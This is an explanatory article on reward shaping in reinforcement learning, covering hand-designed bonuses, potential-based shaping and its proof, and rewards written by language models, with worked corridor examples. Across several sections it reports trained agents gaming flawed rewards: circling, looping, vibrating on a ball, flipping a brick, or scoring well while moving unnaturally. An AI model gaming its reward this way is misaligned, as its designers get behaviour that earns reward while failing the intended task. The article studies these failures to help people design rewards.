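# Reward shaping in reinforcement learning: hand-designed bonuses, potential-based shaping and similarity to demonstrations

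## Rewards, sparse tasks and demonstrations

Reward shaping means adding extra reward to a task so that a reinforcement learning agent learns it faster. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, the agent is a program that learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number (the reward), and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that earned more. This suits tasks where a designer can recognise success but cannot write down the steps that lead to it, such as getting a robot arm to put a block on a shelf. It works poorly when success is so rare at first that the agent has almost nothing to learn from. Extra reward along the way is a common remedy, but it is risky because training does not distinguish the added reward from the task's own. A careless addition can produce an agent that is very good at something other than the intended task.

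### States, actions and returns

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by acting on an environment. The state describes the current situation, such as the agent's square on a grid or the angles and speeds of a robot's joints. At each step, the agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which may be zero or negative. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and training changes this rule but not the environment.

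An episode is one attempt at the task. It ends when the agent enters a terminal state, through success or failure. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats a terminal state as one that leads only back to itself with a reward of 0, so the agent receives no further reward.

The task reward, written R, is the reward that defines the task before anyone adds to it. A good policy earns a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less:

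G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, sets how much a reward one step later is worth. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 on the first action, 0.9 on the second, and 0.81 on the third. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the assumed chance that the interaction ends at the next step. Under either interpretation, a γ below 1 makes it better to reach the same reward sooner.

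The environment and the policy may both be random, so an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, the average return over all possible outcomes. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action there and following a given policy afterwards. An agent that knew the Q-values of an optimal policy could act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

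Murphy uses a small example to show how the discount factor affects these values. Three ordinary states form a column with a terminal state at each end. The agent can move up or down, and it receives a reward of 1 for entering the bottom state. With γ = 0, only the last step down has any value, so the agent gets no guidance in the other states. With γ = 1, moving up and moving down from the middle state have the same value, because an agent that goes up can still come back and collect the full reward. With γ = 0.9, the detour reduces the discounted reward, so moving down is strictly better.

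### Why sparse rewards make learning slow

A sparse reward is a task reward that is zero almost everywhere, for example one that pays only on success. It is often the easiest reward to write down correctly. The difficulty lies in learning from it, and Q-learning, a standard method, makes the difficulty easy to see. In its simplest form Q-learning keeps a table with one Q-value for each pair of state and action, and after every step it corrects one entry:

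Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The new state is s′, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate, which sets how far each correction goes. If the whole table starts at zero, the bracket stays at zero and the table does not change as long as r is zero, so the agent can take a million steps without learning anything. Morere, Francis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration* that an algorithm in this situation can do no better than explore in all directions until it finds the first positive reward.

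In some tasks, an agent acting at random can take a very long time to reach its first reward. Salimans and Chen (2018) illustrate this in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* with a toy problem called the blind cliff walk. The agent starts at one end of a row of N states and is rewarded only for reaching the other end. One action moves it forward one state, and the other sends it over the cliff and back to the start. Acting at random, it needs on the order of 2^N steps to reach the reward once, which is about a thousand steps for 10 states and about a billion for 30.

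Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that researchers use to test exploration, has much the same structure. To earn the first reward, a key, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, get over a moving skull and climb up a third ladder. The chance of doing all this at random is the product of the chances of doing each part, and Salimans and Chen estimate that random play earns about one reward every half a million steps.

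Sparse tasks vary widely in difficulty. In the cliff walk, a random walker's expected time to reach the reward grows exponentially with length because every mistake erases all the agent's progress. In a plain corridor, where a wrong move sets the agent back only one cell, the expected time grows with the square of the length, which is slow but still feasible. A shaping reward that looks impressive on one sparse task may therefore have been tested on a much easier problem than a shaping reward used on another.

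Most agents act only partly at random. A common rule, ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest current Q-value most of the time and a random action with a small probability ε. This helps little before the first reward, when the Q-values carry no information. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the agent may get stuck in familiar behaviour that earns nothing. The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) calls sparse-reward tasks almost impossible for undirected exploration like this, since the agent has no local indication of how to improve.

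Finding the reward once is not enough either. *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration* (2020) notes that the rarer the rewards, the more repetition the agent needs to work out which actions were responsible for them. Under the Q-learning rule, this happens because the first success changes only the last action's Q-value. The action before it gains value on a later visit, when the maximum in the bracket is no longer zero, and earlier actions gain value in the same way, one step at a time.

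The same paper's small example is Taxi, in which a taxi on a 5 × 5 grid picks up a passenger at one corner and drops them off at another. Completing the trip gives a reward of 20, each action gives a reward of −1, and the episode stops after 200 actions. Taxi is in practice a sparse task as well, even though the reward is never zero before the end, because a penalty that is the same for every action doesn't indicate which action to prefer.

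### Adding a shaping reward

A shaping reward, written F, is any extra reward that a designer adds to the task reward R to speed up learning. The agent trains on R + F, but R alone still measures whether it does the task. In the Q-learning rule, r + F replaces r, so the bracketed term can differ from zero on the first step, long before the agent has seen the goal.

A textbook chapter from the University of Queensland describes shaping rewards such as F as small intermediate "fake" rewards, which a person usually programs by hand using knowledge of what a good solution looks like. The chapter acknowledges that anyone who could write a perfect shaping reward would not need reinforcement learning, because an agent could follow that reward greedily. Useful shaping rewards are therefore nearly always imperfect, and it matters a good deal how their imperfections affect learning.

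The simplest shaping reward is a direct bonus, which the agent receives at each step for its state or action. For example, an agent might receive 0.1 for every step it spends within a metre of the goal, and it can keep collecting this bonus by staying there. A shaping reward can instead be based on change, so that the agent gains reward by moving closer to the goal and loses reward by moving away. Murphy notes that an added reward can, in general, change which policy is optimal.

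Three kinds of shaping reward are widely used. Hand-designed bonuses reward the agent according to something the designer can measure, usually distance to the goal or progress towards it. Potential-based shaping gives each state s a number, its potential Φ(s), and adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) when the agent moves from s to s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that rewards of this form leave the optimal policies unchanged. Demonstration-based rewards score the agent by its similarity to recordings of someone or something doing the task.

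The families overlap because the designer chooses the source of the information separately from how to add it to the reward. Distance to the goal and similarity to a recorded demonstration can each be used as a direct bonus or as a potential.

### Demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording of a successful attempt at the task. It may contain only states, states and actions, or only video. Salimans and Chen's demonstration for Montezuma's Revenge recorded the state, action and reward at every step. They played the game themselves, using a tool that let them rewind and correct their mistakes, and produced about 15 minutes of play that scored 71,500 points. A demonstration can also come from a planning algorithm. Morere and colleagues used one to find initial solutions to a task, which then served as the demonstrations.

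An agent can learn from a demonstration without being rewarded for similarity to it. Salimans and Chen started each episode from a state near the end of their recording, where a reward was only a few moves away. Once at least 20% of the parallel copies of the agent did as well from there as the recording had, they moved the starting point back a little, and they continued until the agent was playing from the beginning. On the cliff walk, the method reduces the time from exponential in N to quadratic. On Montezuma's Revenge, the agent reached 74,500 points. It mostly followed the recorded route but picked up more diamonds and exploited the reappearance of a key, a feature of the game Salimans and Chen had not known about.

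This was a single training run that took two weeks on 128 graphics processors. The method only works where the designer can reset the environment to an arbitrary state, which rules out most physical robots. A demonstration shows one way of doing the task, not necessarily the best. Because this agent trained on the game score alone, it lost nothing by leaving the recorded route when it found something better. An agent that also earns reward for resembling the recording may lose some of that reward by leaving, and how much it loses depends on how the designer rewards similarity.

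### A task with two corridors

A small made-up task can put numbers on this. Two corridors connect a start to a goal and meet only at those two points. The short corridor has three cells between the start and the goal, so it takes 4 moves. The long corridor has five, so it takes 6. In a corridor the agent can go forward (towards the goal), go back or stay. At the start it can step forward into either corridor or stay. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, everything else gives 0, and γ = 0.9. There is no time limit.

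An agent that walks straight through the short corridor earns its reward on the fourth action, so the reward is discounted three times. An agent that walks straight through the long corridor earns its reward on the sixth action, so the reward is discounted five times.

| Behaviour | Moves to the goal | Return on the task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 4 | 0.9³ = 0.729 |
| Long corridor | 6 | 0.9⁵ = 0.590 |
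| Never arriving | none | 0 |

The short route is best, by about 0.139, which is exactly the return lost by wasting two moves. An agent that stays at the start for one step and then takes the short corridor still gets 0.9⁴ = 0.656, and one that stays for two steps gets 0.590, the same as for the long corridor. An agent one step into the long corridor is five moves from the goal in either direction, so going on and going back are equally good. From any cell further along, it should go on.

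The only demonstration goes straight through the long corridor. It succeeds, with a return equal to 81% of the best possible, but contains no evidence that the short corridor exists.

The task is easy to explore. An agent that picks uniformly among its three options reaches the goal after 36 steps on average, and it arrives by the short corridor three times out of five. With both corridors ten times as long, the average would be 3,600 steps. Credit for reaching the goal must also propagate back to earlier steps. If the agent walks straight down the short corridor each time, the Q-value of entering it does not rise above zero until the fourth trip. A shaping reward could save some of this effort, but the example is too small to show much about the savings on real tasks, which have to be measured by experiment. It does allow an exact calculation of which behaviour each shaping reward makes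 optimal.

A shaping reward for this task therefore has to speed up learning and keep the short route best when the agent is rewarded with R + F. Checking the second requirement means comparing the short route with never arriving, as well as with the other corridor. Never arriving is worth 0 under the task reward alone, but a bonus for standing in a particular cell can raise that value, and with no time limit the agent can stand there indefinitely.

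## Hand-designed distance and progress bonuses

An engineer who wants to speed up learning on a task with sparse rewards usually starts with whatever the simulator or the robot can measure. For a robot arm, that might be the distance from the gripper to an object, whether the gripper is holding the object, and how high the object is above the table. The engineer turns each quantity into a reward term computed at every step, then adds the weighted terms to the task reward. If the trained agent hovers over the object without gripping it, the engineer raises the weight on gripping and trains again.

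Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, built a typical reward of this kind. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on a second one, in episodes of 150 steps (7.5 seconds). Their full reward had three fixed levels and two terms that varied smoothly with distance:

| Situation | Reward per step |
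|---|---|
| Fingers approaching the first brick | rising from 0 to 0.125 |
| Fingers around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Held brick approaching its place on the second | rising from 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |

They tried four versions of the reward and trained ten agents on each. With the reward for stacking alone, the agents learned nothing. Adding the reward for lifting the brick taught them to grasp, but very slowly. Adding the reward for reaching the brick helped them learn to grasp much faster, but they got no further, because carrying the brick towards its place earned nothing extra until they had stacked it. Only the full version, with the smooth terms, taught the whole task from ordinary starting positions.

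### A distance bonus in the corridor task

The two-corridor task shows how such a bonus affects the best policy. Let d be the fewest moves needed to reach the goal from the state the agent has just entered. On every step that does not end the episode, the agent now receives a bonus of w(1 − d/5), where w is a weight the designer chooses. The bonus is 0 in the first cell of the long corridor, where d = 5, and rises to 0.8w in the cells next to the goal. When the agent enters the goal, it still receives the task reward of 1, but no bonus.

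This gives the agent useful information on its first move. Stepping into the short corridor earns a bonus of 0.4w, staying at the start earns 0.2w, and stepping into the long corridor earns nothing. An agent that walks straight through the short corridor collects 0.4w + 0.9 × 0.6w + 0.81 × 0.8w = 1.588w in bonuses on top of its 0.729.

An agent that stays forever in the last cell before the goal receives a bonus of 0.8w at every step, which with γ = 0.9 adds up to 0.8w / (1 − 0.9) = 8w. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the bonuses. So when w exceeds 0.125, the agent gets a higher return by never entering the goal.

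| Behaviour from the start | Return on R + F | w = 0.1 | w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor to the goal | 0.729 + 1.588w | 0.888 | 1.047 |
| Long corridor to the goal | 0.590 + 1.466w | 0.737 | 0.884 |
| Short corridor, then wait beside the goal | 7.42w | 0.742 | 1.484 |

Even with a weight of 0.2, which limits the bonus to 0.16 per step, the agent may earn more from the bonus than the 1 it gets for reaching the goal. It maximises total reward, and it can collect the bonus repeatedly but the task reward only once.

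The safe range also depends on the discount factor. Waiting beside the goal is worth 0.8w / (1 − γ), so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the limit on w from 0.125 to 0.0125. A designer who chose w = 0.1 and later raised γ to 0.99, perhaps to help the agent plan further ahead, would get an agent that waits. With γ = 1 and no time limit, no positive weight is safe.

A common fix is to turn the bonus into a penalty, so that each step subtracts wd/5 from the reward. Waiting beside the goal then loses 2w in total, so finishing is always better. But if the task has a way to fail, the penalty can make failing the better choice. Suppose a pit beside the start ended the episode with a reward of 0. The short route would now return 0.729 − 1.122w, so for any w above 0.65 the agent would do better to jump into the pit.

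Popov and colleagues' reward avoids the problem differently. Their episodes ran for the full 150 steps, and the agent kept receiving 1 per step for the stacked bricks until the end, four times the reward for only holding a brick up. If the corridor task also gave 1 per step at the goal, waiting next to the goal would bring more reward only for w above 1.25. However, rewarding every step at the goal changes the task reward, and it does not suit a task that ends at success.

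### Bicycle, ball and brick

The best-known failure of a progress bonus comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent earned a bonus for heading towards the goal, and heading away from it carried no penalty. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward whenever it approached the goal and losing none when it moved away.

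Toryn Klassen's 2016 presentation of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* gives a numerical example of a progress bonus that rewards moving back and forth. States lie in a row, each step gives a reward of -1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Adding a bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal raises the reward for a forward step to 2, while a step back still gives -1. Each forward-and-back pair therefore gains 1, so an agent can earn more than the goal's 100 by repeating the pair enough times.

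Discounting limits the harm a progress bonus can do but does not eliminate it. In the corridor task, suppose each step towards the goal, except the last, earns a bonus of b, and steps away carry no penalty. An agent in the cell next to the goal can step back and forth for a discounted total of 4.74b, which exceeds the reward for reaching the goal when b is above about 0.211. Penalising steps away from the goal would remove the incentive to loop, and potential-based shaping gives an exact rule for setting the penalty.

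The soccer case, which Ng and colleagues also report, involves a bonus for an event. Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Shaping*, describes designers who wanted a soccer-playing robot to score goals and added a reward for getting the ball. The agent learned to "vibrate", touching the ball over and over, and never tried to score. Possession is useful in soccer, but a player can touch the ball many times in the time it takes to score once. Parr notes that rebalancing the two rewards could in principle fix this, but that the balance is hard to get right. He gives no numbers, so the anecdote illustrates a mechanism but can't show how common the problem is.

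Popov and colleagues' brick-stacking task shows a different sort of failure, in which the idea behind the bonus was fine but the measurement was wrong. The grasping reward depended on the brick's position, and at one stage of the design the code used the wrong reference point on the brick. The arm flipped the brick and collected the reward, presumably because flipping it raised that point without any lifting. Popov and colleagues ran into two other failures while adjusting the same reward. In one, the reaching and grasping terms taught the arm a grip that made stacking impossible. In the other, the arm would not stack the brick at all, because the grasping reward stopped before the much larger stacking reward began, and this short dip was enough to hold the agent back.

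### When the straight line leads to a wall

In the corridor task, d counts moves, so from every cell some move reduces it. Designers rarely have that number, since knowing it for every state amounts to already knowing the shortest route. They usually have the straight-line distance, which ignores walls. In a maze, the right route may first lead away from the goal, and an agent that gets more reward for being close will tend to settle in a nearby dead end. This is a local optimum, where every small change to the policy lowers the reward, although a large change would raise it considerably.

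A distance reward can fail even when it doesn't change which policy is best. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) showed this in a two-dimensional maze, using a shaped reward that depended only on where the agent was when the episode ended. The reward was 1 within a small radius of the goal and minus the distance to the goal everywhere else. Ending at the goal therefore scored highest, so circling like the bicycle's could not be optimal. The agent was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. It learned to exploit a corridor at the top of the maze and did not reach the goal in any of five runs.

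Their remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs the agent twice from the same start towards the same goal and treats each attempt's endpoint as a place for the other to avoid. An attempt that reaches the goal still gets a reward of 1. Otherwise, its reward is its distance from the other attempt's endpoint minus its distance from the goal, with a maximum of 0. If both attempts stop at the same dead end, 3 metres from the goal, each gets −3. If one instead stops 5 metres from the goal and 4 metres from the other, it gets −1, a higher reward even though it ended further from the goal. The algorithm also leaves the closer attempt out of the update unless it reached the goal or the two ended near each other, which stops the policy from settling where the closer attempt stopped. As the agent learns to reach the goal, the reward becomes sparse again.

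With this change the agent solved the maze in all five runs. Five runs per method is a small sample, but five successes with the change against none without it is a clear difference. Hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a success at reaching wherever it ended, and a curiosity bonus for unfamiliar states each succeeded in one run of five. Both methods learn from the sparse reward without a distance bonus. Sibling Rivalry requires that the task be to reach a goal state and that the experimenter can set both the start and the goal of each attempt.

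### How engineers choose the terms and weights

A review of published work suggests that even careful designers can make these mistakes, at least for self-driving cars. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined 19 papers that trained driving agents with reinforcement learning and judged that 13 of them used shaping. The bonuses and penalties encouraged cars to stay near the centre of the lane, pass other vehicles, avoid changing lanes or steer straight. These are good habits in ordinary conditions, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

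Knox and colleagues looked closely at ten of the papers, eight of which used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping reward from the task reward, and only two acknowledged using shaping. A reader therefore can't tell whether a bad policy comes from poor learning or from a reward that favours bad driving.

To check the rewards without training anything, they compared a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Nine of the ten papers gave enough detail for the calculation, and seven of those nine rewards scored the crash higher, because the reward for half a journey outweighed the penalty for a collision. They also calculated how often a car could crash, among otherwise successful trips, before leaving it parked scored higher. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, it could crash about 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for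 a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't matter.

One reason to keep collision penalties low is that an agent that drives badly at first may learn from a heavy penalty not to move. Knox and colleagues accept this and suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the agent improves, so that the reward is distorted only temporarily.

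Comparing trips in this way takes little effort and also works for other tasks. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how well the preferences implied by a reward function match a person's preferences over sets of trajectories (the courses that episodes take). Such a metric can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they want.

All eight research teams who described their design process to Knox and colleagues had worked by trial and error. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum, trained an agent, and changed the weights or terms until they were satisfied with the result. This process probably catches spectacular failures, and Knox and colleagues saw none in the driving papers. But they worry that it also fits the reward to one learning algorithm and one length of training.

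Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found evidence for this worry in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Their computational experiments confirmed that a reward function can suit one algorithm and one set of training settings but do badly with others. Our corridor bonus with w = 0.1 shows this on a small scale, since it works at γ = 0.9 but fails at γ = 0.99. Booth and colleagues then asked 30 expert practitioners to design rewards, and 68% overfitted theirs to their choice of algorithm or settings. The experts typically set rewards by judging how good each action was in each state, which can make 0.16 per step look harmless next to a reward of 1, but the learning algorithm maximises the total reward.

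### Rewards written by language models

Large language models can write code, and a reward function is usually a short program, so researchers have begun using these models to write reward functions. The results are mostly weighted sums like the hand-designed ones, and they fail in similar ways. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for small grid worlds. In DoorKey-8×8, where the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, one of the rewards gave the agent 0.02 for every forward step. The agent walked in circles and completed the task about 5% of the time. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, receiving 0.02 at every step indefinitely gives a discounted total of 2, which is more than the reward for completing the task.

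Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding. The other recurring fault in the generated code was misreading how the environment works, for example by mixing up the numbers that stand for actions. They also tried letting the model revise its reward up to three times after short test runs, with warnings about likely faults. The table gives success rates at the end of training, averaged over ten runs, for four of their nine grid worlds.

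| Task | No shaping | Model, one attempt | Model, with revisions | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Shaping helped a lot in the first two tasks. In the other two, where an unshaped agent already succeeded fairly often, every shaped reward, including the hand-designed ones, did worse on average than no shaping.

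It is less clear how much the revisions themselves contributed, because the prompts for the two model conditions also differed in how much guidance they contained. When Wang and colleagues tested three models on two tasks with the same guidance from the start, none of the six differences between the first attempt and the revised reward remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Much of the improvement may come from describing the environment properly and warning the model about common faults before it starts. For DoorKey-8×8, the choice of reward seems to matter far more than luck in training. Wang and colleagues trained agents on five generated rewards with five random seeds each, and attributed 96% of the variance in success to the reward, with an interval from 66% to 100%.

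*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published methods that automate proposing a reward, training a policy on it, evaluating the result and revising the reward. In one run on a button-pressing task, a model wrote eight rewards for the same description, and the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%. The study also tested 30 design choices, such as how much feedback the model gets between attempts, and only four clearly helped.

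More troubling, the study found that policies can score well while behaving badly. HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, defines a reward for each task. Of 67 policies trained for walking and crawling, nine earned more than 75% of that reward, and the two raters judged all nine unnatural. Simple scripts that made the robot hop along facing backwards or rock in place scored about as well. In a simulated care task, a policy that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. The raters were two of the study's own authors, but hopping backwards is hard to mistake for walking. Automated search can find better weights for a given score, but if the score is flawed, the search will exploit the flaws.

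### Why hand design persists

Despite this record, people still write rewards by hand, partly because the result is easy to inspect. The limit of 0.125 in the corridor task comes from one line of arithmetic, and Knox and colleagues found most of the faults they reported by calculation, without training an agent. A bonus produced by a trained model has no such formula to check.

Hand design also needs no demonstrations, which can be hard to collect and may not exist for a robot with an unusual body. It often works. The agent trained with the hand-written reward solved DoorKey-8×8 every time, and Popov and colleagues' final stacking policies succeeded in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starts. Trial and error is also less objectionable for tuning a shaping reward than for tuning the task reward. Knox and colleagues consider it appropriate when the designer keeps the two separate, because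 the task definition then stays fixed while the shaping reward changes.

Distance and progress bonuses are particularly well suited to simulation because the simulator tracks every object's position. Popov and colleagues could read the positions of both bricks at every step. They point out that using the same reward on a real arm would require extra equipment to locate the bricks.

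## Potential-based shaping and the proof that it preserves optimal policies

Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle rode in circles because it paid nothing for moving away from the goal. Potential-based shaping sets the missing charge exactly. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the task reward, where Φ(s) is the potential that the designer gives to state s. This works like a loan. The agent receives γΦ(s′) for arriving in a state and pays back Φ(s′) when it leaves. The repayment comes one step later, so discounting multiplies it by a further γ, and the two amounts cancel. A state with a high potential still attracts the agent, because the loan comes straight away, but visiting it again and again brings no profit.

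Klassen's presentation of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* uses potentials to fix the row-of-states example, where every step had a reward of −1 and a flat bonus for forward steps let an agent gain reward by going back and forth. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row and no discounting, a forward step gives −1 + 3 = 2 and a backward step gives −1 − 3 = −4. A step forward and back therefore totals −2, the same as before shaping.

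### Adding up the shaping rewards

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The discounted sum of its shaping rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) from the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on down the line. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only the two ends survive:

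γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends, the first of these terms shrinks to 0, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If the episode ends in a terminal state whose potential is 0, the term is 0. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy from that state by the same amount. This holds for every course the episode might take, so it also holds for the average return when the environment is random.

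For the two-corridor task, let Φ = 1 − d/5, where d is again the fewest moves to the goal, except at the goal itself, where Φ = 0. This potential uses the same information as the direct distance bonus. The start has a potential of 0.2, and the three cells of the short corridor have 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

| Move on the short route | Shaping reward | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to first cell | 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.16 | 0 |
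| First to second cell | 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.14 | 0 |
| Second to third cell | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.12 | 0 |
| Third cell to goal | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 1 |

With discounting, these rewards add up to 0.529, which is the original 0.729 minus the starting state's potential of 0.2. Whatever else the agent might do from that state, its total would also be 0.2 lower.

| Behaviour from the start | Return on R | Return on R + F |
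|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 0.729 | 0.529 |
| Stay one step, then short corridor | 0.656 | 0.456 |
| Long corridor | 0.590 | 0.390 |
| Never arriving | 0 | −0.2 |

Waiting beside the goal, which ruined the direct bonus, now earns 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08 a step. An agent that walks to the last cell and waits there forever gains 0.383 on the way and loses 0.583 by waiting. Its total is −0.2, the same as for an agent that never leaves the start.

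The γ in the formula must be the discount factor that the agent trains with. If a programmer leaves it out and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the bonus, an agent with γ = 0.9 gains 0.2 for stepping from the second cell to the third and loses only 0.18, after discounting, for stepping back. The net gain of 0.02 is small, but it rewards the agent for moving back and forth, which is the same flaw as in the bicycle example.

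Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that individual steps around a loop can earn positive shaping reward, and sometimes all of them do, so it is too strong to summarise the result, as people sometimes do, by saying that a loop earns no shaping reward. For example, with the potential Φ = −d/5, waiting beside the goal earns 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.2 = 0.02 a step, or 0.2 in total if the agent waits forever. Entering the goal earns the same 0.2 at once, plus the task reward of 1. Since the start now has a potential of −0.8, all returns rise by 0.8, to 1.529 for the short corridor, 1.390 for the long one and 0.8 for never arriving. Their order and the gaps between them stay the same.

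Without discounting (γ = 1), γ^T no longer shrinks, so the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches a terminal state. The corridor task does not satisfy this because the agent may stand still forever. Suppose the designer multiplies the potential by a factor k. An agent that waits beside the goal keeps the 0.8k of shaping reward that it would lose on reaching the goal, and this exceeds the goal's reward of 1 once k is greater than 1.25.

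### The proof with Q-values

Adding up episodes shows that policies keep their order from a given start. The proof in Klassen's presentation works with Q-values instead, and so covers every action in every state at once. Let Q*(s, a) be the Q-value of action a in state s when the agent acts optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which equates the value of an action with its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action after that:

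Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

Here E averages over the states s′ that might come next, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and inside the average both add and subtract γΦ(s′):

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

Moving Φ(s′) inside the maximum changes nothing, because it is the same number for every a′. The terms γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) are the shaping reward F. Writing Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) gives

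Q̂(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the task with reward R + F. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the optimal Q-value of the shaped task is Q̂, which equals the original optimal Q-value minus Φ(s).

Φ(s) does not depend on the action, so subtracting it changes the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount and preserves their ranking. At the start of the corridor task, the optimal Q-values were 0.729 for stepping into the short corridor, 0.656 for staying and 0.590 for stepping into the long corridor. Shaping lowers them to 0.529, 0.456 and 0.390. This step of the proof fails if the potential also depends on the action.

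Klassen adds that the identity holds for any policy, not just an optimal one. A policy that falls 0.01 short of the best return in the original task therefore falls exactly 0.01 short in the shaped one. This is reassuring because training usually stops at a good but imperfect policy.

### What the converse says

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. For any shaping reward F that is not derived from a potential, there is some combination of transition rules and task reward R for which training on R + F favours a policy that is worse under R. According to the abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, without further assumptions about the task, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping may lead to suboptimal policies, except multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, which does not change which policies are preferred.

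Roughly, this is because potential-based shaping gives the same total bonus for any two equally long routes between the same two states, since the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. Any other form must give different totals for some pair of such routes, and an adversary can then build a task in which those routes are the only choices. For example, suppose the agent gets a bonus of 0.1 for entering a blue cell, and one route passes through a blue cell while the other passes through a white cell where the task reward is 0.05. The white route is better under the task reward, but the agent takes the blue one.

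The converse describes what can go wrong when the designer assumes nothing. It doesn't imply that every useful shaping reward must be potential-based, though Bahrpeyma notes that readers sometimes take it that way. The direct distance bonus with w = 0.1 is not potential-based, yet it left the short corridor best at γ = 0.9. Establishing that required a calculation with the full map, which a designer who uses a potential can skip.

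### Safe changes in a known environment

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes preserve the optimal policies when the environment's transition rules and the discount factor are fixed. A new reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R if and only if there is some function Ψ of the state such that, for every state s and action a,

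E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality exactly when a is optimal in s under R. Ψ(s) is the best return available from s under the new reward. The designer may choose these numbers freely, as long as every optimal action reaches them and every other action falls short, by however much.

Potential-based shaping belongs to this family. If V*(s) is the best return from s in the original task, shaping corresponds to the choice Ψ(s) = V*(s) − Φ(s). But the family is much larger. For example, setting Ψ to 0 everywhere allows a reward of 0 for each optimal action and −1 for all others, which no choice of potential produces in general. Such a reward would be very easy to learn from, but writing it down requires knowing the optimal policy. The wider family is therefore not much help in designing a reward. It is more useful for testing a proposed bonus, such as the corridor's distance bonus.

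Potential-based shaping has fewer alternatives if the designer wants to preserve more than the best action. Skalse and colleagues also considered a policy that makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The only changes to the reward that leave such a policy unchanged are potential-based shaping and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering its expected reward. The scheme that gives −1 for every error does change the policy, because it treats a moment's delay and a fall off a cliff as equally bad.

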